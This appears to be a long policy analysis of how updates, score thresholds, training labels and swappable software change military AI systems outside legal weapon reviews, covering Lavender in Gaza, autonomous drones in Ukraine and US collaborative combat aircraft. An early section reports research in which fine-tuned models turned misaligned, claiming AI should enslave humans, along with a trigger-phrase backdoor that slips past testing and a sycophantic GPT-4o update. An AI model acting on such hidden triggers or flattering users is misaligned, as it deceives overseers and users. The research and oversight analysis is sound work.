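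In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former national security officials Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum. Nguyen thinks it settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do, and wants Congress to set those limits. Horowitz welcomes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility for AI, but commanders can do little to exercise that responsibility if nobody tells them that the model has changed.

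### Insecure code and unrelated answers

A rule about material changes works only if somebody can recognize one. This can be difficult with LLMs, as Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it.

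The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20 percent of its answers as misaligned. Some recommended harmful acts, and others argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the altered model's rate was about 6 percent.

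The researchers also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code. Another learned from the same kind of insecure code, but in its examples the user said they needed it for a computer security class. Neither became misaligned. An official who knew only that a supplier had added 6,000 programming examples to a model's training could not have predicted which model would become misaligned.

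In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. The model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 50 percent of the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent.

Rare failures are harder to find in testing than frequent ones. If a model gives a bad answer 20 percent of the time, the chance that 20 independent answers are all acceptable is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, so a 20-question test would almost certainly reveal the problem. A model that gives one bad answer in 1,000 has about a 74 percent chance of passing 300 independent trials. If a trigger phrase causes the bad answers, testers who didn't know the phrase would probably approve the model.

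In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) soon found the same effect with different training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. A team at OpenAI also reproduced the effect and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

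These experiments show that a model's behavior can change far outside the subject of its new training data, so testing only that subject is not enough. They can't show how often an ordinary update goes wrong, because the researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, and none of the experiments used Claude Gov or a targeting platform. The trigger experiment also gives some technical support to Michael's concern about hidden behavior, though its result applies to every supplier's models and not particularly to Anthropic's.

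### Different versions under one name

Ordinary updates have changed commercial models in ways their makers did not intend. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

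A model that tends to agree with its user could mislead an intelligence analyst. If the analyst already suspects that a building is a command post, the model will produce reasons to support the suspicion. A test with neutral questions might not detect this tendency.

An improvement can also change how people use a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek updated its R1 model in May 2025, changing the name only by adding a date. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 70 to 87.5 percent. It also used more tokens (word fragments) to reason through each question, an average of about 23,000 instead of 12,000. If the model generated tokens at the same speed as before, users would wait nearly twice as long for an answer, and an analyst with a deadline might not wait for it.

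Faults in the computers that run a model can make its answers worse even when the model stays the same, so a record of the model's version would show no change. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of task and, in the worst hour, affected 16 percent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4.

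These cases involve commercial services, which companies update centrally for millions of people. A military customer can avoid many unexpected changes by keeping a fixed version on its own servers, as the Pentagon apparently did with Claude Gov. The system's behavior then changes mainly when someone installs a new model or alters the software around it. Even a better model can introduce negative flips, so each new model needs to be compared with the old one on the same questions.

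For Maven, the most useful questions would be ones analysts have already asked, together with the reports the platform supplied at the time and answers that people have since checked. The Pentagon could run this comparison if it stored its prompts and kept a copy of the old model. Anthropic could not have run it because it could not see those prompts.

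## Lavender: changing the score at which a person is marked as a target

A military can change whom its software marks as a target without replacing the model, by moving the decision threshold. Israeli intelligence officers say this happened in Gaza with Lavender, a system that scores people by how likely they are to be militants. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says Lavender is only a database.

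The officers' accounts appear in Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. Several officers support some of the main claims, but other claims come from only one officer.

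### How the officers say Lavender worked

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza, which had about 2.3 million residents, a score from 1 to 100. The score estimates how likely a person is to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it looks for the same characteristics in everyone else.

*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) is an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, two researchers who concluded that the use of Lavender violates the law of war. Rehak identifies Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning. The developers start with a few confirmed militants and a very large number of people whose status nobody has confirmed, and the software ranks the second group by resemblance to the first. Because this data contains no confirmed civilians,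 someone has to check a sample by hand to find out how often Lavender marks a civilian.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. Until then, Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. After the check, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

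The 90 percent figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed. It is also approximate. If the staff found 30 errors among 300 people, for example, the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 14 percent.

The claim about the threshold comes from a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. On days without enough high-scoring targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more. The pressure may have started at the top of the government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

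Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, or roughly one resident in 62. B. said this was a peak and that the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar". Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

B. spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant before approving a strike, and checked only that the person was a man, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could not catch what B. called the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

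The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, E., said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other sources say the army began using Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war and did so most widely some weeks later. If E. is right, the army probably attacked far fewer of the 37,000 than the other accounts suggest.

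### The Israeli reply

In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

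In a longer account, last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorized intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The IDF says that a name's presence in the database cannot be the only basis for treating someone as a target. It also says that it regularly updates and verifies the data, and that such tools reduce analysts' errors. The account does not mention a score or a threshold.

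Much of this reply concerns what the procedures require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be true if units under pressure skipped steps. The two sides do contradict each other about the score, and on this point a 2023 lecture by the colonel in charge of the AI center of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives the officers some outside support. The colonel described a system that rated people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people made the final decisions. The army had first used that system in May 2021, so it may have been a forerunner of Lavender.

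There is less support for B.'s claim that the threshold for an attack changed with demand. Another senior officer has described a similar setting in the Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings as targets. If analysts normally ignored anything that scored below 80 percent, for example, they could look at lower scores in wartime. But that was a threshold for investigating a building, which is much less dangerous than a threshold for bombing a home.

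Later reporting has not settled the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) also described Lavender as rating people to label them as military targets. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel describe the killing of civilians in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the filmmakers neither independently verified the testimony nor asked the IDF to respond. It also points out that the 24 talk about different subjects, so their number lends their claims less support than it seems to. No official inquiry appears to have published findings on Lavender's threshold.

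### One model, two thresholds

Suppose Lavender gives a man in Gaza a score of 72. It doesn't mark him as a target when the threshold is 75, but it does if an officer lowers the threshold to 70. The man has done nothing new, and the developers haven't changed the model's weights or code. A regression test comparing everyone's scores before and after would find no difference. But the army acts on the list of people marked, which depends on the threshold as much as on the weights.

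The officers' figures are 37,000 people marked and a 10 percent error rate, which means 3,700 people wrongly marked. Suppose the army then lowers the threshold and marks 10,000 more people. If 30 percent of them are not militants, the number wrongly marked rises to 6,700.

| | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
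| New total | 47,000 | 6,700 | about 14% |

The list has grown by 27 percent and the number of errors by 81 percent, but a commander who sees only the overall error rate will see a rise of about four percentage points. The old list has nine militants for every error, while the added group has just over two.

If the scores are useful, the error rate rises as the score falls, so people just below the old threshold are more likely to be civilians than people above it. The 30 percent error rate for the added group is an average. The 5,000 people with higher scores might have an error rate of 20 percent and the other 5,000 a rate of 40 percent. Lowering the threshold again would add a group with an even higher rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that a low threshold could result in "an effectively indiscriminate campaign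 against a population".

The army could work out the added group's error rate from the two averages. If the old list has *N* people and an error rate of *a*, and lowering the threshold adds *n* people and changes the overall rate to *b*, the added group's error rate is

((*N* + *n*)*b* − *Na*) / *n*.

Here the formula gives (6,700 − 3,700) / 10,000, or 30 percent. To use it, the army would have to check a sample at each threshold, and the officers describe only one sample. If the threshold was lower on a later day, that sample contained nobody from the group added that day, and the 90 percent figure doesn't apply to them. Even a new random sample of 300 from the longer list would include only about 64 of the added people. Drawing all 300 from just below the old threshold would be better.

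Even with a fixed threshold, the error rate could have changed. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar system and lists frequent changes of phone and address among the signs of militancy. People who flee their homes in a war often change both. If Lavender used these signs, the war would have raised many civilians' scores, and more civilians would have passed the same threshold.

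### Who counts as an operative

Developers can also change whom a system marks by changing the labels in its training data. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers, who do jobs such as rescue and firefighting. The team also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

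Raising the threshold won't reliably prevent errors caused by mislabeled training data. If developers label rescue workers as operatives, the model learns to associate a rescue worker's pattern of calls with militancy, and civilians with similar patterns may score in the 90s. To fix this, the developers would have to correct the labels and retrain the model.

The error check can miss the problem too. Under the IDF's published standard, a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organized armed group or directly participate in hostilities. The staff who checked the sample reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. Suppose they counted 270 of 300 people as correctly marked, but 40 of the 270 were rescue workers and ministry clerks who had no part in the fighting. The error rate would be 10 percent by affiliation with Hamas and 23 percent by the IDF's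 standard.

B. said that the army sometimes defined an operative more broadly, and that Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defense workers. The developers may have changed the training labels, or someone may have lowered the threshold. An officer can reverse a lower threshold in seconds. New labels affect the scores only after retraining, which at least leaves new weights that a reviewer can ask about.

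### How many civilians an attack may kill

Abraham's sources also described a limit on how many civilians the army could expect to kill in an attack on a suspected junior militant. One source said it was up to 20, and another said up to 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and later rose again. The film's title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) explains that "twenty NAZA" meant approval for up to 20 civilian deaths. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and never by category.

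This limit is separate from Lavender's threshold, although people use the word "threshold" for both. The NZ Herald, for instance, reports the view that the IDF had "lowered its threshold for the acceptable civilian casualty rate". Raising the limit from five to 20 lets the army bomb a man already on Lavender's list while more of his family are at home, but it doesn't add anyone to the list.

The threshold affects how many civilians die for each militant killed. One officer gave the example of a marked man at home with ten civilians. A strike that kills everyone inside kills ten civilians if the man is a militant. If Lavender marked him by mistake, the strike kills eleven civilians and no militant, although the officer who approved it counted ten.

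Suppose the army destroys 100 such homes. If they all belong to people on the old list, which has an error rate of 10 percent, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, or about 11 civilians per militant. If they all belong to people in the added group, the strikes kill 70 militants and 1,030 civilians, or about 15 per militant. The officers' estimate before each strike is ten civilians in both cases. To judge proportionality, a commander therefore needs to know the error rate among people with similar scores as well as the number of people in the house.

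### What an Israeli weapon review would cover

Israel never joined Additional Protocol I but reviews weapons under binding IDF directives, as Yaron (2016) told a UN meeting in Geneva in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. A military lawyer asks whether forces can use the weapon discriminately, whether it is "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits or restricts it. The review covers the weapon's planned uses and the normal circumstances of its use, and it must take place before a weapon project is formally approved. If lawful use depends on restrictions, the reviewers require the IDF to include them in its operational directives.

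Yaron's statement is the only item on weapon reviews in the IDF's *Publications*, a list from its military lawyers. The statement has no rule on when a modified weapon needs another review. The IDF has not said publicly whether anyone reviewed Lavender. It could argue that a database isn't a weapon, although some legal scholars think decision-support systems should be reviewed as means of warfare.

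If lawyers did review Lavender, their review should cover the definition of an operative, because developers build that definition into the model before any commander sees a list. A commander who receives a name with a score of 93 can't tell from the score that the training examples of operatives included rescue workers.

The limit on civilian deaths is mainly a matter for targeting decisions and rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may attack), because commanders judge proportionality attack by attack. Israel drew a similar line in its 2024 submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, warning against confusing rules that depend on context with the legality of a weapon itself. However, Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, and a general policy of bombing junior militants at home could count as one, but the three questions in Yaron's statement concern only weapons.

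The threshold is the hardest of the three to place. Israel's first question is whether forces *can* use a weapon discriminately. If they can use Lavender that way with the threshold at 95, the answer would still be yes after an officer lowered it to 60, because 95 would still be available. A review that stopped at this question would not catch a bad setting.

The threshold's effect depends on what analysts do with the list, which is the best reason to let the people who use the system set it. If analysts investigate every name thoroughly, as the IDF says they must, a low threshold mainly adds to their work and may help them find a militant with an unusual profile. If they check only that the person is a man, they can approve thousands of civilians as targets at the same threshold. Reviewers should therefore consider the threshold together with the human check that follows. They could allow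 a score of 60 as a reason to investigate someone, forbid attacks based on any score alone, and require a new sample whenever somebody lowers the threshold.

The sample is necessary because nobody can see a 30 percent error rate in a single strike. Ben Daniel argues that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, and that judging them this way reveals almost nothing about the result once an army produces targets by the thousand. Checking the whole list would address part of that objection, but the check would have to include the step at which people on the list become targets for attack. One of Abraham's sources said he once decided on his own to add about 1,200 targets to a system that tracked when people came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He did not need to change a score or a threshold to do it.

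## Drones that gain or exchange autonomy through software

With Lavender, a person still had to approve each strike, however little time officers spent on its lists. Added software can let a drone attack without that approval, and the drone may look the same afterwards. Russia and Ukraine have both tried this on small, cheap drones during their war. The US Air Force is building larger, jet-powered drones designed so that it can replace one company's software with another's.

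### From piloting to target selection

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio or through a fiber-optic cable. A strike with one such drone typically takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Jamming, hills or distance can cut a radio link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. To make the drone less dependent on its pilot, engineers connect its camera and flight controls to a small computer whose software can take over several tasks.

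One function that software can add is navigation. The computer stores images of the terrain along the route, compares them with the camera's view and corrects the course. The drone can then reach an area without a pilot or a satellite signal, though a person still chooses what to hit. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed.

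With target lock, the pilot picks an object on the screen. The software records what the object looks like, finds the closest match in each new video frame and steers the drone to keep that match in view. The NZ Herald reported that the Ukrainian company Vyriy demonstrated this on its chief executive, with a drone locking on to him and following him by itself as he rode a motorcycle down a dirt path.

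Target recognition software helps the pilot choose a target by labeling objects in the video, such as trucks or fuel tanks. CSIS's study of Ukraine puts its range at an average of 1 kilometer in combat and up to 2 kilometers in good conditions, compared with 300 meters earlier. According to the study, the models need continuous updates with new data because the enemy keeps improving its camouflage.

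The longer range also means that more time passes between the pilot's decision and the drone's arrival, even though the pilot's role is described the same way at both ranges. At 60 miles per hour, a drone covers 300 meters in about 11 seconds and a kilometer in about 37. If the pilot locks on to a parked truck and then loses the link, a farmer has about three times as long to walk up to the truck at the longer range.

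The last task is target selection. The recognizer already gives each object a label and a score, and the tracker already follows whatever object it receives. A programmer can change the software so that, instead of waiting for a pilot to pick an object, it sends the tracker the highest-scoring one whose label is on a list of permitted types. The camera, computer, motor and warhead can all stay the same, so a physical inspection might not reveal the change.

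### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front about two years earlier in a fully autonomous "Terminator mode". According to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), they were to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed.

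"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He supplies drone technology, so he has an obvious interest in making the product sound effective. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defense minister, also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as far back as 2024. His statement makes the basic claim that drones have killed soldiers autonomously fairly credible, though outsiders can't use either man's account to check how the drones chose their targets or whether they hit anyone else.

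The accounts differ on how the autonomous attack began. Small Wars Journal reports that somebody switched the drones into autonomous mode. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drones were cut off from their communications link and relied on onboard AI to find and attack targets. Both could be true if the crews cut the link on purpose.

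How a drone comes to choose its own targets matters to a reviewer. If an operator has to switch that mode on, a commander can restrict it to places without civilians, but if the drone enters it whenever it loses its link, an enemy with a jammer can trigger the change, possibly over a village. Designers can program a drone that loses contact to fly home, crash in a field, continue toward a target the pilot has already picked, or look for a target itself. A lawyer would see these as four quite different weapons, though a programmer might switch between them by changing one setting.

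### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and choose its own exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

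Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage from this strike and other Molniya attacks on the city, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The officials said the computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code listing the kinds of target it was trained to recognize. Air defense officials also said the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

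The missing antenna and the radio silence show that no pilot was steering by radio, but not that the drone selected a target, because a drone flying to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code is better evidence, since a list of target types has little use on a drone that only flies to coordinates. However, the public has to rely on the officials' description of the code. The officials showed Kramer's newspaper two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that these contained its computers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article.

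The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the propane tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the deaths therefore seems to have been bad navigation rather than an error in recognizing the target. The drone could have scored very well in a test of its target recognizer alone. People, not the software, had decided to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city.

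The drone may not count as autonomous under the American directive. The tanks at one gas station might count as a target group that an operator had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. But it was autonomous if its software would have attacked any propane tank it passed on the way. The classification depends on a few lines of code that limit where the recognizer may look for targets.

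The computer is easy to get, with versions starting at $249. Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. Like the hypothetical army that put tires on its tanks, defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This gives the drones' makers a reason to retrain the software.

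Both incidents show that a piloted drone needs little extra equipment to select targets itself. An armed force that has approved a piloted drone could make the same change in a workshop. Neither incident shows that anyone altered a weapon after lawyers had reviewed it. Nobody has published a review of either drone, and Homeland Security News Wire notes that neither case involved a system that was already adapting to battlefield data.

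Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 applies to them. Ukraine's position on record concerns the operator's role. In June the defense ministry said that with a new generation of interceptor drones, which shoot down incoming attack drones, the operator selects the target and orders the attack before the interceptor completes it, according to Outlook India (2026). This statement covers only one kind of drone, and it doesn't establish who approves a software update or whether a lawyer sees it first. Fedorov said that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

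There are serious arguments for making such drones. Pilots have become prime targets, and jamming the radio link doesn't stop a drone that can operate without one. Some experts also told Kramer that a weapon that can check its target before it strikes is safer than an artillery shell, which hits whatever is there. That comparison is fair if the drone replaces a shell, but a drone that replaces a pilot who can see a child in the video and turn away has to be good at recognizing children as well as tanks.

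### Aircraft with replaceable software

The US Air Force plans to change its drones' software routinely. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters and take orders from the fighter pilots. In 2024 it chose General Atomics (YFQ-42A) and Anduril (YFQ-44A) to build the first ones.

Each aircraft has two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and is supplied by its manufacturer. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out an order and can come from another company. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, an Air Force officer compared mission autonomy to "the pilot in the seat". The two layers communicate through a common interface that the government owns, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

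The Air Force tested the idea in flight in early February 2026, when Sidekick, a Collins Aerospace program, controlled a YFQ-42A drone. An operator on the ground sent commands for more than four hours, and General Atomics said the drone followed them accurately, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026).

On February 24, a YFQ-44A switched mission software in flight. After the aircraft took off and flew to a designated point, Shield AI's program Hivemind took control and completed a series of tests. Anduril's own program, Lattice, then replaced Hivemind and repeated the tests before the aircraft landed. These details come from Anduril, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* also quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the official responsible for the program, who announced the switch at a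 conference. At the time, the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first group of aircraft.

Northrop Grumman has made a similar switch on its Talon IQ test aircraft, from Hivemind back to its own program, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the government's page on the standard.

General Atomics and Anduril won production contracts in June. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in flight and left it to work out how to follow them. The drone performed only simulated combat tasks. On October 26, several of the aircraft flew in formation under Hivemind's control to practice tactics against distant air targets, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The Air Force wants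 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

These were all tests during development, not changes to a weapon already in service, but they show that the Air Force will be able to make such changes very easily.

### What the common interface guarantees

If the aircraft and the mission software both follow the interface standard, the software can direct where the aircraft flies, and companies no longer have to rebuild their programs for each airframe. One official said that replacing an operator's display and controls used to take four months and now takes less than five hours in the laboratory, according to Military Embedded Systems. Open Arsenal reports that moving mission software between aircraft takes hours instead of months.

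Two autonomy programs can behave differently on the same drone. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out how to use the aircraft, said the systems are neither the same nor completely equal. The Air Force compares the software to a pilot. Two pilots can sit in the same seat and use the same controls, yet one might fire at a distant aircraft while the other flies closer to identify it.

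In a made-up example, the standard requires mission software to report each object's type and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Program A and program B both report "enemy fighter, 0.9". In tests, program A is right 95 times out of 100 when it gives that score, and program B is right 70 times. Both messages have the correct format, so the aircraft accepts them and every connection works. If the rules let the drone treat any "enemy fighter" with a score of 0.9 or higher as hostile, replacing A with B raises the number of mistakes from 5 to 30 per 100 such reports.

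Hivemind and Lattice completed the same tests in February, but they may still behave differently. Both could complete a test that requires an interception even if one passed close to an airliner on the way and the other didn't.

In July the Air Force published the standard and said that it allows rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness" (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*). In its 2025 briefing, *Air Dominance Architectures*, the Department of the Air Force had promised only to minimize the effects on airworthiness. Both claims concern whether the aircraft can fly safely. A weapon reviewer must also consider which aircraft the drone would shoot at, and an update can change that without affecting flight safety.

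The design does help reviewers. Because the airframe and flight software stay the same, testers can run two mission programs through identical simulated missions and compare what they do. This would reveal negative flips, which are cases the old program handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Shield AI already has to fly Hivemind on both companies' aircraft in simulation.

The time available for testing may be the bigger problem. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. If the aircraft lands at 4 p.m. and takes off at 8 a.m., the testers have 16 hours. Completing 300 independent trials without a failure would support an error rate below 1 percent, but the testers would have to finish one every 3.2 minutes. Only a simulator can run trials that fast, and the quality of its results depends on how well it imitates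 real radar, weather and enemy pilots.

The interface should also let the Air Force send new behavior to its entire uncrewed fleet at once. This avoids the confusion of having two versions in service under one name, but it also spreads any undetected fault to every aircraft. Releasing the update to ten aircraft first might expose the fault before it reaches the rest.

Mid-air software changes also call for better records. If a drone fired at the wrong aircraft during a flight like the one in February, investigators would need to know which program was in control when it fired, not just the aircraft's name and the date. Jensen wants human pilots to discuss each flight with the software afterwards, using a language model that explains the drone's actions. That could help pilots, but the explanation would come from another model, which might produce a plausible but false one. A plain log of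 software versions, orders and times would be more reliable, though harder to read.

Under the Pentagon's rules on variants, the senior officials' approval could fail to cover a new mission program if its algorithms differ substantially from those they approved. Whether a collaborative combat aircraft needs that approval at all depends partly on what the fighter pilot orders it to do. An order to attack a specific aircraft leaves the choice of target with the pilot, while an order to clear an area of enemy aircraft may leave it to the software. The same drone running the same version of a program could therefore be semi-autonomous under one order and autonomous under another.

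### When only the human role changes

A policy change can also alter how much autonomy weapons have across a whole force. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, its procedures for deciding what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

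These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are a forecast and don't by themselves authorize anyone to hand over a decision. The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the statement doesn't contradict the chapter's account of a possible future. But the latest public edition of the document dates from 2018, so it is hard for outsiders to follow how the human role is changing.

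Britain is having a similar debate. In June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that defense officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them had told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop." That may be true, but it concerns speed and military advantage. Under Article 36, a British lawyer would have to decide whether the software can tell a soldier from a civilian, and the official's argument is not evidence that it can.

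An operator who must approve each attack has the same role as a Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode, while one who only monitors has the same role as a crew in automatic mode, where the weapon can fire unless the crew stops it.

Version 2 of the tank finder flagged 18 tanks and 20 civilian trucks. Suppose it controls a weapon that hits everything it fires at, and an operator has time to examine only half of the flags, 9 tanks and 10 trucks, but judges each of those correctly.

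| | Tanks hit | Trucks hit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve each attack | 9 | 0 |
| Operator can only stop attacks | 18 | 10 |

The software, the operator's skill and the time available are the same in both rows. A commander would see twice as many destroyed tanks and might reasonably call the new arrangement a success. The ten trucks were hit because the operator didn't have time to stop those attacks too, so the number of trucks hit depends heavily on how many flags arrive per minute. Monitoring works much better for a ship defending itself against a few missiles over open sea than for a road full of traffic.

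### A review that assumed a human choice

A reviewer who approved this weapon on the understanding that a person confirms every target has not approved its use without that confirmation. If the approval makes human confirmation an explicit condition, commanders who drop it are using the weapon outside its approval, even if a new doctrine permits this. If the reviewer only assumed it, the file may contain no condition that a commander would notice breaking.

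American rules cover part of this. As CSIS explains in *Defining Autonomy*, the directive defines an autonomous weapon by the human's role in targeting, not by what the system is made of. A weapon that could already fire without approval may therefore need the senior review once operators only monitor it, unless an exemption applies. The Army's rule on field modifications fits less well, because no soldier has altered anything. Britain has promised a further review after any change in how a system is used, which should clearly cover this case. Letting software start attacks that people used to start could also count as a new method of warfare under Article 36.

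CSIS proposes going further by extending the American definition to software that commands weapons, even if it runs far away from them. Its paper also favors moving faster toward autonomy. The change would cover a program that assigns targets to a hundred simple drones, none of which selects targets itself. Without it, officials could review each drone, find that it only carries out commands, and never examine the program that issues them.

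The condition "a human selects the target" is also too vague to be useful, because an operator who presses a button every two seconds satisfies it. The reviewer would have to record what the operator sees, how long they have for each target, and what the weapon does if they don't respond or the link goes down. For the weapon in the table, test reports on the recognizer would be identical before and after the change, because the recognizer would flag 18 tanks and 20 trucks both times. The lawyers would learn about the ten trucks only if someone sent them the operators' new instructions.

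## American software procurement: accepting a system that is never finished

The buyer of the tank finder tested and signed for it only once. The Pentagon now tells its software-heavy programs to accept new versions for as long as a system is in use. Officials therefore have to decide repeatedly whether a version is good enough, and many of their decisions concern security, cost or schedule rather than which vehicles the software flags.

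### Repeated releases

The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). The Defense Innovation Board (2019), a panel of outside advisers, had already called the Pentagon's approach to software broken, saying it took too long, cost too much and put troops at risk by delaying tools they needed.

The pathway has two phases. During planning, a program writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and maintaining the software. During execution, developers build a first usable version, give it to users and keep releasing improvements. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, the official guide, describes teams from government and industry that use automated tools to test and certify the software as they develop it.

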